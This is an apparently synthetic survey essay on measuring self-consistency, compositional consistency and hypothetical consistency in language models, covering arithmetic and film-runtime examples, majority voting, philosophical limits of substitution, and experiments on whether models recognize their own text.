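# Self-Consistency and Compositional Consistency as Tests of Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models

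## Accuracy, consistency and multi-step questions

A language model is self-consistent if it gives equivalent answers to equivalent questions. Researchers test for this by asking a model the same thing in two ways and comparing the replies. With a multi-step question, they can ask the whole question at once or go one step at a time. One example, from *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023), is "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?"

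Answering the question requires choosing a film and then finding its length. In the example, the model names *Everything Everywhere All At Once* when asked for the best movie of 2022, and gives 2 hours 19 minutes as the answer to the whole question. The model could still contradict itself in two ways.

Suppose a model answers *Everything Everywhere All At Once* when asked "what is the best movie of 2022?" If it says *Turning Red* when asked what its response to that question *would be*, it has failed to predict its own answer, which Chen and colleagues count as a failure of hypothetical consistency. If it gives the running time of *Everything Everywhere All At Once* as 2 hours 19 minutes, but that of "the best movie of 2022" as 1 hour 40 minutes, it has failed at compositional consistency, because it has given two running times for what it considers the same film. An evaluator can detect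 both failures without knowing which film was really the best.

### What happens when someone asks a model a question

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The input text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion. The model produces the completion one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

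A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random, favoring the more probable tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. For example, if a model gives 40% to "Everything" and 35% to "Top" (as in *Top Gun: Maverick*) after "The best movie of 2022 is", greedy decoding will always begin the answer with "Everything", but with sampling, two people who send the same prompt may get different films.

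Some of the contradictions found when measuring consistency come only from random sampling. In their review, *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn that sampling at high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because it produces tokens that the model would normally avoid. For this kind of test, Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes the randomness but leaves the model's sensitivity to wording. If a slightly different prompt changes the probabilities to 36% for "Everything" and 38% for "Top", the greedy answer switches films.

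Experimenters often put a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, into the prompt before the real one. The examples are just more text for the model to continue; it isn't trained on them. If three questions about running times come first, each answered only in hours and minutes, the model will probably answer the fourth in the same form.

It matters whether a model answers directly or first writes out its reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a parking lot that holds 3 cars when 2 more arrive. A direct answer is "5". With a chain of thought, the model first writes that there are 3 cars already, 2 more arrive and 3 + 2 = 5, then answers 5. For the film question, a chain of thought would include the title before the running time, so the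 model could read the title when working out the running time. If the model answers directly, anything it does to choose a film has to happen within the computation that produces the running time.

Chen and colleagues argue for compositional consistency with direct answers in mind. Newer reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, complicate this a bit. Such a model may show its user a single line, but that line is not a direct answer in the sense above if the model wrote out its reasoning first.

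Separate calls to a model share no memory. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". Anthropic describes the main interface to its Claude models the same way, and has developers send the full conversation history with every new message. Both companies also offer features that store the conversation for the developer, but the model must still receive the earlier text with each call, and OpenAI bills for it again as input.

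Unlike a person, a model that has just picked a favourite film does not remember its choice in a fresh call. The two calls share only the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so any agreement between them must come from the weights or from luck. An experimenter who wants to ask a question one step at a time must therefore copy each result into the next prompt. She asks for the film, then puts the model's reply, called the sub-answer, into a second prompt that asks for that film's running time. The reply to the second prompt is the decomposed answer, which she can compare with the direct answer to the whole question. The model cannot tell where the title in the second prompt came from. Anthropic points out that developers can even write earlier "assistant" turns themselves.

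### Being right and agreeing with oneself

Accuracy measures whether a model's answers are true, and consistency measures whether they agree with one another. A model can score high on either one and low on the other, and two cases from the older literature illustrate the two combinations.

A system can answer consistently without being accurate, as a baseline in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner et al., 2021) shows. The paper tested models on sentences with a blank at the end, such as "Homeland premiered on ...", and paraphrases such as "Homeland originally aired on ...", and measured how often they filled both blanks with the same answer. The baseline ignored the subject of the sentence and always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, so it named the same network for every TV show. It was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate.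 Ranking by consistency alone would put it above BERT-large, one of the better models at the time, which was right 48.1% of the time and consistent across 61.1% of the paraphrase pairs.

*BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) illustrates the opposite case with a made-up example. A model classifies ten items, then classifies them again with the two texts in each item swapped, which shouldn't change the answers. It is 80% accurate both times, but it gets the last two items wrong in the first round and the first two wrong in the second, so its answers are inconsistent on 40% of the items.

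That 40% is also the highest possible rate of disagreement. If each item has one right answer, the same in both rounds, then two different replies mean that at least one is wrong. A model with accuracy *a* in each round therefore disagrees with itself on at most 2(1 − *a*) of the items, which is 40% when *a* is 0.8, 10% when *a* is 0.95, and zero when *a* is 1. Perfect accuracy would therefore guarantee consistency, but a model that scores 80% on a benchmark can still contradict itself often. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) treats performance that looks adequate but is unstable as a distinct type of failure.

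When a question has one right answer, contradictory replies prove that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Agreement proves much less, because a model may repeat the same mistake however the question is phrased. Consistency and accuracy do tend to go together, though. Elazar and colleagues split their facts into those that a model got right under at least one phrasing and those that it never got right. BERT-large was 65.2% consistent on the first group and 48.1% on the second. The difference is real, but far too small to use consistency as a measure of knowledge.

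A practical advantage of testing consistency is that it needs no answer key. "Best movie of 2022" is a matter of opinion, so accuracy on that step isn't well defined, but the two contradictions over the running time can still be checked. Multi-step questions also let consistency tests detect failures that a score on single facts would miss. Song and colleagues describe a common pattern in which models can handle each component of a problem but fail to integrate them. Such a model might name a film and correctly give its length when asked separately, yet get the running time wrong when a single question combines both steps.

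### What "self-consistency" means

The word "consistency" has several meanings, which differ enough to cause confusion. Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition in the literature, and noted that some authors leave the term undefined. Their own review uses "self-consistency" in one place to mean that explanations stay stable when the input varies, and in another to mean that a model's reasoning agrees with its final answer.

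Paraphrase consistency, which Elazar and colleagues measured, is the oldest of the relevant senses of consistency. It means that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Deciding whether two answers conflict still takes some judgement. Elazar and colleagues counted NBC and ABC as contradictory answers about where *Seinfeld* first aired, and two different cities as contradictory answers about a person's birthplace, but not a city and the country it is in. They also left out facts with several right answers, such as which countries border Greece, where Albania and Bulgaria are both correct.

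Jang and colleagues treated consistency across paraphrases as one of several kinds of consistency, some of which are based on rules of logic. Negation requires opposite verdicts on a claim and its opposite. Models of the time broke this rule when they completed "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with the same word. Symmetry requires the same verdict when two inputs are swapped, in tasks where their order is irrelevant. Transitivity requires a model that accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z to accept that X implies Z. A model that follows one rule may still break another. When judging whether two sentences mean the same, BERT-large changed its verdict in only 6.8% of cases after the sentences were swapped, but it kept its verdict in 90.8% of cases after one sentence was replaced with its opposite.

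Those results come from models that are now several generations old, but this family of tests is still in use. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) presents tests for negation, transitivity and implication, as well as mutual exclusivity, where two claims can't both be true.

Then there is the sense that most people in the field will think of first. Wang and colleagues gave the name "self-consistency" to a way of getting better answers, which is really majority voting. It works as follows. Prompt the model to write a chain of thought. Instead of decoding greedily, sample many chains for the same question. Then throw the reasoning away and keep the final answer that turns up most often. In symbols, if the *m* sampled chains end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

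$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if chain *i* ended in answer *a* and 0 if it didn't. With 40 chains per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

The benefit of voting among answers from the same model is usually explained by the fact that different correct lines of reasoning arrive at the same answer, while mistakes scatter. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also gives this explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the right answer can win even if only 30% of the chains reach it. If the other 70% spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each of those gets 7%. If 40% of the chains instead reach the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and more samples make this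 result more certain. A weak model also has less to gain. UL2, a much smaller model in the same experiments, improved from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

Both of these books still call the method "Self-Consistency". From here on, though, this report uses "self-consistency" as Chen and colleagues do, to mean that equivalent prompts get equivalent answers, and calls Wang's method "majority voting". Majority voting repeats one prompt and takes the most common answer, whereas a test of self-consistency changes the prompt and checks whether the answer stays the same. A model could fail this test even if all forty of its replies to each prompt agreed. For example, every reply could name *Everything Everywhere All At Once* as the best movie of 2022 when asked for the best movie, give 2 hours 19 minutes when asked for that film's running time, and give 1 hour 40 minutes when asked for the running time of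 the best movie of 2022.

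## The two kinds of consistency and the argument for them

The contradiction over running times appears when a tester replaces "the best movie of 2022", a phrase inside a longer question, with the model's own answer to it. Chen and colleagues define compositional consistency using this substitution, and hypothetical consistency using a closely related one. The formal definitions show what the argument for these tests assumes, and some of those assumptions are shaky. Arithmetic is a better example than films here because the value of (2×3)+4 is not in dispute.

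### Templates and equivalent prompts

A template is a prompt with exactly one blank. If $p'$ is a template, $f(p', p)$ is the text that results from putting the prompt $p$ into the blank. For example, if $p'$ is "(...)+4" and $p$ is "2×3", then $f(p', p)$ is "(2×3)+4". If the template is only a blank, the result is $p$ itself.

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the model gives a single answer, $g(p)$, to each prompt $p$, and the tester can feed that answer back in. $f(p', g(p))$ is the template with $g(p)$ in the blank. If the model answers "6" to "2×3", the filled template is "(6)+4", or 6+4.

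The last part of the formalism is a relation, $p \sim q$, which means that the strings $p$ and $q$ are equivalent. Chen and colleagues leave the exact sense to each task, but roughly, two strings are equivalent if swapping one for the other doesn't change the meaning of the whole text. Every string is equivalent to itself, equivalence works in both directions, and if $p \sim q$ and $q \sim r$, then $p \sim r$. A question can also be equivalent to its own answer, for example "4+2" $\sim$ "6". The tests need this because they replace questions with answers. The right answers come from an ideal model called the gold distribution.

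A further rule connects equivalence with templates:

$$p \sim q \iff f(p', p) \sim f(p', q) \ \text{ for every template } p'.$$

For instance, 2×3 is equivalent to 6, so (2×3)+4 is equivalent to 6+4. The rule is false as stated, for reasons given below, but it works in arithmetic as long as there are enough brackets.

In these symbols, self-consistency means that

$$p \sim q \ \Rightarrow\ g(p) \sim g(q) \ \text{ for all prompts } p \text{ and } q.$$

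This comes from earlier work, such as that of Elazar and colleagues on paraphrases. For hypothetical consistency, Chen and colleagues use templates that leave every prompt $p$ equivalent to the original, so that $f(p', p) \sim p$. They intend "what would your response to ... be?" as one such hypothetical template. A model is hypothetically consistent if $g(f(p', p)) \sim g(p)$ for every prompt and every hypothetical template, meaning that its prediction of its own answer matches the answer it gives.

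Self-consistency implies hypothetical consistency. Let $p$ be any prompt and $p'$ any hypothetical template. By definition, $f(p', p) \sim p$. A self-consistent model gives equivalent answers to equivalent prompts, so $g(f(p', p)) \sim g(p)$, which is hypothetical consistency. Equivalently, a model that mispredicts even one of its own answers isn't self-consistent. The proof depends on its first step, which assumes that asking a model what it would answer to a question is equivalent to asking it the question.

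Under both definitions, a model that fails on one prompt is not consistent. Chen and colleagues think it is likely impossible for a model to be hypothetically consistent on every prompt, so they measure a consistency rate, the share of tested cases in which the answers match.

### Four ways to answer (2×3)+4

For compositional consistency, the tester compares the model's answers to $f(p', p)$, the whole question, and $f(p', g(p))$, the same question with the model's sub-answer in place of the step. Chen and colleagues check whether the sub-answer is right, so that $p \sim g(p)$, and whether the direct and decomposed answers agree, so that $g(f(p', p)) \sim g(f(p', g(p)))$. The table shows the four possible outcomes of these checks for (2×3)+4, with two rows for the first because the final answers can agree and be either right or wrong.

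| Sub-answer to 2×3 | Direct answer to (2×3)+4 | Decomposed answer | Sub-answer is | Final answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10 (to 6+4) | right | agree | consistent |
| 6 | 11 | 11 (to 6+4) | right | agree | consistent |
| 6 | 11 | 10 (to 6+4) | right | disagree | inconsistent |
| 7 | 11 | 11 (to 7+4) | wrong | agree | inconsistent |
| 7 | 10 | 11 (to 7+4) | wrong | disagree | neither |

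In the second row, the model gets both 6+4 and the whole question wrong but still passes, because it makes the same mistake both times. The result doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct.

The bottom two rows are harder to defend. In the fourth, the model makes one mistake, 2×3 = 7, and its other answers, 7+4 = 11 and (2×3)+4 = 11, are consistent with that mistake, but the row counts as inconsistent. In the last row, the model's answers amount to 2×3 = 7, 7+4 = 11 and (2×3)+4 = 10, which can't all be true, yet this contradiction isn't counted as an inconsistency.

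Chen and colleagues give a reason for leaving out the last case. They can't call it consistent, because the sub-answer needn't have anything to do with the direct answer. But they don't think they can call it inconsistent either, because when the sub-answer isn't equivalent to the step, a model may have good reason to answer the two versions of the question differently. This reasoning has some merit, since (2×3)+4 and 7+4 are different questions, with the right answers 10 and 11, and the model in the last row gets both right. But the same reasoning would excuse the fourth row, where the two final questions aren't equivalent either, and nothing in the definition of self-consistency forbids a model from giving the same answer to different questions.

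The measure therefore mixes correctness with consistency. In an invented example, a model answers 100 expressions. In 40 the sub-answer is right and the final answers agree, in 20 it is right and they disagree, in 10 it is wrong and they agree, and in 30 it is wrong and they disagree. If the measure counts the group of 10 as inconsistent and excludes the group of 30, the consistency rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, although the final answers agree in only 50 cases out of 100. If the model then gets worse and contradicts itself in the 10 cases where it used to carry its mistake through, those cases are excluded too, and the rate rises to 40 out of 60, or 67%.

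Taken literally, the full definition rules out a model that is consistent but sometimes wrong. It requires the model to answer every step of every larger question correctly. Any arithmetic expression can be a step in a larger one, as (2×3)+4 is in ((2×3)+4)−1, so a model that meets the definition must get every expression right. The model in the table's second row passes the test for (2×3)+4 but fails it for ((2×3)+4)−1.

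Compositional consistency in this sense also doesn't follow from self-consistency, although Chen and colleagues present it as a narrower type of self-consistency. A model that answers 0 to everything is self-consistent. When asked for 2×3, it gives a wrong sub-answer, and its two final answers agree. This is the table's fourth row, so the model counts as compositionally inconsistent. Self-consistency does imply the weaker claim that the two final answers agree whenever the sub-answer is right.

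The formal definition also can't be applied to the film example, because it requires checking the sub-answer and the first step there has no right answer. Later researchers dropped this check and compared only the final answers, a measure known as operadic consistency. Most of what follows concerns agreement between the direct and decomposed answers.

### Equals for equals

These answers should agree because equals may be substituted for equals, a rule familiar from school algebra. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* states it as a rule of inference. From "$t_1 = t_2$" and a sentence that contains $t_1$, you may infer the same sentence with $t_2$ in its place, provided that the swap doesn't alter the rest of the sentence. For example, Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia.

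Now take a model that makes no mistakes, and write $v$ for the true value of an expression. Its sub-answer is right, so $g(p) = v(p)$. By substitution, putting the sub-answer into the question doesn't change the question's value. The model also answers both versions of the question correctly, so

$$g(f(p', g(p))) = v(f(p', g(p))) = v(f(p', p)) = g(f(p', p)).$$

The first expression is the decomposed answer and the last is the direct answer. A model that answers every question correctly therefore passes the test. So if the two final answers differ, at least one of three answers is wrong: the sub-answer, the direct answer, or the answer to the question with the sub-answer put in. The disagreement doesn't show which. In the last row of the table, the direct answer is correct and the error is in the sub-answer.

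With three answers that could be wrong instead of two, the ceiling on disagreement is higher than for a question asked twice: at 95% accuracy on each kind of prompt, it is 15% instead of 10%. The ceiling rises with the number of steps. A question with ten steps involves ten sub-answers and one direct answer, so at the same accuracy the final answers could differ up to 55% of the time. (They might differ far less often, if the errors happen to coincide.)

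A model must agree with itself to be right on every step and on the whole, but it can agree with itself and still be wrong about everything. For example, a model that answers 7 to 2×3, 12 to (2×3)+4 and 12 to 7+4 is consistent but gets all three wrong. Imel and Qi (2026) make the same point about probabilities in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, which tests whether the probabilities that a model gives to a claim and to its opposite sum to one. A model that always reports 0.5 passes perfectly, but its reports are useless. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) want developers to train models for self-consistency, but they warn in *Position* that a model could learn to avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers. They recommend training for consistency only together with another objective, such as helpfulness, or with a limit on how far the model may drift from its original behaviour.

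Agreement is also easy to reach when the rest of the question discards information. A model that takes 2×3 to be 7 can still answer 0 to both (2×3)×0 and 7×0, and "yes" when asked whether 2×3 is greater than 4. Its final answers agree and are all correct, so they don't reveal the mistake. Questions with many possible answers are therefore much more informative than yes-or-no questions for testing whether a model combines its steps properly.

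Philosophers of language call the assumption behind all this compositionality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, a language is compositional if the meaning of each complex expression "depends on, and depends only on" its structure and the meanings of its simple parts. But "2×3" and "6" have different meanings, even though both refer to the number six, because a child can understand both without knowing that they are equal. Likewise, "the best movie of 2022" doesn't mean *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, even if it refers to that film.

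The tests therefore need a different principle, that the reference of the whole depends only on its structure and on what its parts refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) distinguishes this principle from the one about meaning, and points out that the most common argument for compositionality supports only the one about meaning. The argument is that people understand sentences they have never heard before, so they must work out the meaning from the parts. This doesn't show that any two expressions for the same thing are interchangeable. That hardly matters in arithmetic, because people designed the notation to make such expressions interchangeable, but it does matter in English.

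### Where substitution breaks down

The clearest failures involve quotation marks. The answer to "How many characters are in '2×3'?" is three, but the answer to "How many characters are in '6'?" is one, even though 2×3 is 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the example "'Bachelor' has eight letters", which is true but becomes false if you replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". The usual explanation is that using an expression differs from mentioning it. "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a person, whereas "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name itself.

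The rule that ties equivalence to *every* template does not account for this, and under it no string would be equivalent to any other. For example, the answer to "is '...' the same string as '2×3'?" is yes with "2×3" in the blank and no with "6", so the rule makes 2×3 and 6 not equivalent. A template of this kind exists for any two different strings. Self-consistency would then require only that a model give the same answer to identical prompts, and every model would pass because greedy decoding guarantees this.

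The rule can fail even without quotation marks. Putting "3+4" into the template "2×..." gives 2×3+4, which is 10, while putting "7" into it gives 2×7, which is 14. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a replacement counts as a substitution only if the expression replaced is a genuine constituent of the larger one. The characters "3+4" occur in 2×3+4 but aren't a constituent of it, because the multiplication comes first. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by putting brackets around each nested expression.

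English questions offer more ways to go wrong:

- "Could the best movie of 2022 have been a different film?" Surely yes. "Could *Everything Everywhere All At Once* have been a different film?" Surely not, or at least not in the same sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same effect with "the number of planets", a description that fits different numbers in different possible circumstances, whereas an ordinary name, on the usual view, sticks to one thing.
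- Suppose that the man behind Fred is also the man in front of Bill. In "the man behind Fred saw him leave", "him" is Fred. Swap the descriptions and "him" becomes Bill. This example also comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a tester who pastes sub-answers into longer questions automatically could easily produce something like it.

The best reply is to narrow the rule, as philosophers routinely do. *Classical Opacity*, a paper on whether substitution is always valid, allows the replacement only of names outside quotation marks, and then explores what follows if the principle still has false instances. For the consistency tests, it would be enough to allow only templates whose result depends solely on what the expression in the blank refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) uses negation to illustrate this kind of operator, called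 extensional, since "not A" and "not B" have the same truth value whenever A and B do. Addition and multiplication work the same way with numbers, and I think most people would agree that "the running time of ..." does so with films.

The argument from substitution still holds under this restriction. It relies only on the template in the question at hand, and on only the half of the rule that says whole questions are equivalent if their steps are. However, somebody has to check the templates. This is easy for bracketed arithmetic, but in a large set of natural-language questions, some of the apparent contradictions will probably be due to the tester's mistakes.

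### Asking about the world and asking about the model

The proof that hypothetical consistency follows from self-consistency has a different weakness. It assumes that $p$ and "what would you answer to $p$?" are equivalent, and they don't seem to be. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, it is wrong, because the capital is Canberra. But the right answer to "what would you answer if someone asked you for the capital of Australia?" is "Sydney", because that is what the model would answer. If it replies "Canberra" to this second question, it names the real capital but mispredicts its own answer.

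Two questions with different right answers can't be equivalent, so "what would you answer to ...?" doesn't meet the definition of a hypothetical template unless the model makes no mistakes.

Substitution also fails inside such questions, much as it does in reports of what people believe. The standard example is Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but apparently doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. In a more everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carla may believe that eye doctors are rich without believing that ophthalmologists are, if she doesn't know that the two terms mean the same thing. Some philosophers deny that the two reports of Carla's beliefs differ in truth, and others conclude that no two words are exact synonyms.

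The failure is easy to understand, at least with a language model. If a model answers 10 to (2×3)+4 and 11 to 6+4, then the right answers to "what would you answer to (2×3)+4?" and "what would you answer to 6+4?" are 10 and 11, even though the two sums are equal. The wording of the inner question therefore matters exactly when the model is inconsistent, which is the situation the tests are for. The templates Chen and colleagues used in their experiments also put the original prompt in quotation marks, as in "I predict that the next 3 words after '...' would be", and what follows the quoted prompt depends on its exact words.

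The best reply is to defend the test without claiming the equivalence. The question "what would you answer to $p$?" has a right answer, $g(p)$, which anyone can find by giving the model $p$. A model that gives a different answer has made a false statement about itself. This argument is simpler than the original and doesn't depend on substitution, but it makes hypothetical consistency a kind of accuracy, measured by whether the model correctly predicts its own behaviour.

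Pres and colleagues have a framework that covers this, since it doesn't require prompts to be equivalent. It starts from any relation $R$ between prompts and the relation $S$ that should then hold between the answers. A set of prompts and answers scores −1 if $R$ holds between the prompts but $S$ fails between the answers, and 0 otherwise. For paraphrases, both relations are "these mean the same". For contradictory claims, both are "these contradict each other". Pres and colleagues treat answers that describe the model's own behaviour as a separate, "meta-level" class. Their examples don't include the tests discussed here, but both tests count as forms of consistency under the framework. The compositional test compares two ordinary answers about the world, and the hypothetical test compares an ordinary answer with a description of it.

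A model could still pass the hypothetical test without predicting anything, by ignoring the words "what would your response be" and answering the inner question. Experiments are needed to tell whether models do more than that.

### Computing a step without being able to report it

Chen and colleagues also connect hypothetical consistency with multi-step reasoning more directly. They argue that to answer "what is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?", a model must have stored or computed its response to "what is the best movie of 2022?" Such a model could determine that response without being given the shorter question, and hypothetical consistency would be a sign that it can.

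But a system can compute an intermediate result without being able to report it later. When a pocket calculator works out (2×3)+4, it briefly stores a 6, then displays 10, and no key brings the 6 back. Similarly, a language model that answers directly might use the film to compute "2 hours 19 minutes" but be unable to retrieve it when asked in a different prompt what it would say.

A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model computed the intermediate step. If enough web pages mention the running time of "the best movie of 2022", a model could learn to associate that phrase with the number without using the movie's title.

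Work on models' descriptions of themselves supports the distinction. Pres and colleagues discuss a way to check a model's account of its internal processing. An experimenter runs the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaces part of its internal activity with the activity from "Rome is the capital of", and checks whether the output changes from "France" to "Italy". The model's explanation is consistent if it correctly accounts for the change. Pres and colleagues present such explanations as something to train for, which would hardly be necessary if a model that can perform a computation could automatically describe it. They also warn that a written chain of thought may not match the process that leads to the answer.

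The best reply is to make the weaker claim that a model that fails the hypothetical test can't report what it would answer. The failure isn't evidence of bad multi-step reasoning, because the answer could still have played a part in the model's reasoning on a longer question. But it may matter to anyone who wants to rely on the model's account of itself, for example to find out which film it had in mind.

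The compositional test largely avoids this objection because the tester never asks the model for a report. The tester asks an ordinary question whose answer is a film, then asks for that film's running time. However, a model that gives matching final answers may not have reached them in the same way. For example, it may answer 6 to 2×3, 10 to 6+4, and 10 to (2×3)+4 without computing 6 as an intermediate step in the last problem.

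### Two calls and one set of beliefs

If a friend tells you that *Everything Everywhere All At Once* was the best film of 2022, and five minutes later gives the running time of *Top Gun: Maverick* when asked how long the best film of 2022 is, she has contradicted herself. You can object because she is one person with one set of opinions. But two separate calls to a model share no memory, and each might produce a defensible opinion that contains no contradiction.

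Imel and Qi face this problem in a study of simulated opinions. Each of their agents is a language model that gets a claim, its own previous probability for that claim and the probabilities reported by its neighbours, and returns a new probability. They then prompt the agent again with the opposite claim and subtract each probability from one. If the first prompt has "the token is red", a previous probability of 0.75 and two neighbours at 0.2 and 0.8, the second has "the token is blue", 0.25, 0.8 and 0.2. The factual evidence stays the same. If an agent's reports depended only on the information and not on the wording, its two new probabilities would sum to one. On 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, the reports of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, summed to 1.18 on average.

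Suppose a model reports 0.70 for red and 0.48 for blue in separate calls. Imel and Qi point out that separate calls create separate contexts, so the laws of probability alone don't require the two reports to agree. It would also take further evidence to treat the numbers as beliefs at all. For these reasons, they don't conclude that the model has incoherent beliefs about the token.

Agreement wouldn't settle the matter either, because simple arithmetic can produce it. One of their remedies is to average each report with the complement of the other. If the reports are 0.70 for red and 0.48 for blue, the new probability for red is (0.70 + 0.52)/2 = 0.61, and blue gets 0.39. These sum to one, but the model hasn't changed. In simulations that used such averages throughout, only one of the three small models they tested produced better final forecasts than it did with the better of the two original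 wordings.

Context can also change what a question means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a brown maple leaf that someone has painted green. "This leaf is green" seems true if you are sorting leaves for decoration, and false if you are trying to identify the tree. The meaning of "best" depends on context at least as much. A model might reasonably take "the best movie of 2022" to mean the most successful one after a few example questions about box-office takings, and the one that critics liked most after questions about awards. So if the two prompts contain different examples, different answers needn't conflict. A test that uses such questions has to keep everything but the substituted step the same.

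The objection about beliefs has little force for questions with one right answer, because the argument from substitution doesn't depend on beliefs. If a model answers 6 to 2×3, 10 to 6+4 and 11 to (2×3)+4, one of the three answers is false, and it would still be false if each answer had come from a different person.

Consistency on matters of opinion needs a practical justification. People combine answers from separate calls, and programs that work through a question step by step do so all the time. Imel and Qi simulated such a process with two groups of agents that started as exact mirror images. Both groups received the same evidence, and each agent's report fed into the next round. After five rounds, the groups were no longer mirror images for any of the three models, although the gap didn't always grow from round to round. A similar problem arises if a user asks for the best film of 2022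 in one call and its running time in another, and the model uses a different film in the second call without any indication. She may plan for 1 hour 40 minutes and end up with a film that lasts 2 hours 19 minutes.

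## Tests of whether models can predict their own answers

Chen and colleagues tested the hypothetical consistency of GPT-3 and GPT-4 models between August 2022 and June 2023. Those models are now several generations old, but later researchers improved on the experiment by fixing several of its weaknesses.

### Choosing one's own words from a list

The main experiment used four sizes of GPT-3, which from smallest to largest were ada-001, babbage-001, curie-001 and davinci-003. Half of the 800 test prompts were passages from English Wikipedia articles created on or after 30 June 2021. According to OpenAI's documentation, the models' training data ended that month, so they shouldn't have seen these articles. Each passage had two full sentences and the beginning of a third. The other half were opening lines from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and were more colloquial and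 less factual than the Wikipedia passages.

Each model first continued the text. Then it got a multiple-choice question about what its continuation would be, with five options: its own continuation, those of the three other models, and the words that really came next. In one example, a passage about a quilt signed by celebrities and politicians breaks off after the word "Other", and the options for the next three words are:

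- "notable quilt authors" (ada-001)
- "famous quilts include" (babbage-001)
- "signatures include abolitionists" (curie-001)
- "notable figures whose" (davinci-003)
- "figures represented on" (Wikipedia)

The right answer depends on which model is being tested. For davinci-003 it is "notable figures whose", and for curie-001 it is "signatures include abolitionists".

Chen and colleagues shuffled the options and varied the length of the continuations from one to six words. They averaged the results over four wordings of the question, such as "I predict that the next 3 words after '...' would be" and "my next 3 words would be". Each question followed one to ten solved examples, in which the right answer was always the tested model's own continuation. A model that picks at random would score 20%.

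| Model | Wikipedia | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|
| ada-001, babbage-001, curie-001 | about 20% | about 20% |
| davinci-003 | 26–31% | 30–37% |
| GPT-4 | 17.9–27.4% | up to 59.9% |

The three small models performed at chance and showed no preference for any option. GPT-4 was tested separately, with its continuations replacing davinci-003's, because the two models often wrote the same thing and the list would have contained duplicates. GPT-4 scored highest with six-word continuations. It was the only model that improved as the continuations got longer, although longer continuations should be easier to tell apart because they contain more evidence.

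A model might pick the right option because it remembers the text from training. To check this, Chen and colleagues measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another, as a share of the longer string's length. On average, davinci-003's continuations differed from the real text by 70.3% on Wikipedia and 79.0% on DailyDialog, and from other models' continuations by similar amounts. For GPT-4 on DailyDialog, the distance to the real text was 81.3%. So the models were not just recognizing a memorized passage. But edit distance doesn't measure tone or quality, so the continuations may also differ in an obvious way, for instance if only one of them makes sense.

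The bigger problem is that choosing from a list tests recognition rather than recall. Someone who can't recall a phone number may still pick it out of a list of five. Likewise, a model might choose "notable figures whose" from the list because it looks right, even if it could never have produced those words when asked "what would you say next?"

After ten solved examples in which the right answer was the most fluent of the five options, a model could learn to pick the most fluent option without identifying that option as its own. Another model, shown the same examples, might do just as well. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, so even GPT-4's 59.9% isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge.

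The wording can also lower a model's score, because "I predict that the next 3 words after '...' would be" doesn't mention the model's own continuation. Read literally, the quilt question is best answered with "figures represented on", the words that actually came next, but that answer is marked wrong. The model can learn which reading is intended only from the solved examples.

Chen and colleagues call their rates a likely lower bound on true hypothetical consistency, because a model that answers "notable people whose" instead of giving a letter gets no credit, although the meaning is the same. But a model also gets credit for lucky guesses. If it knows its own text in a share *k* of cases and guesses among five options in the rest, its expected score is

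$$r = k + \frac{1-k}{5}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{r - 0.2}{0.8}.$$

On this assumption, davinci-003's best score of 37% means that it recognized its own text about 21% of the time, and its worst score of 26% means that it did so 7.5% of the time. GPT-4's score of 59.9% corresponds to a recognition rate of 50%. The published rates may therefore be too high or too low.

### Do newer models recognize their own writing?

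Later tests of recognition used longer texts and stronger models, with mixed results. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, write texts of about 100 and 500 words. Each model then judged texts by all ten. When asked whether it had written a text, a model could score 90% by always saying no, since it had written only a tenth of them. The models' average scores were lower, at 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones.

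When the models had to choose a text's author from a list of the ten models, they were right about 10–11% of the time, which is what guessing would give. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that "gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real," and ruled itself out.

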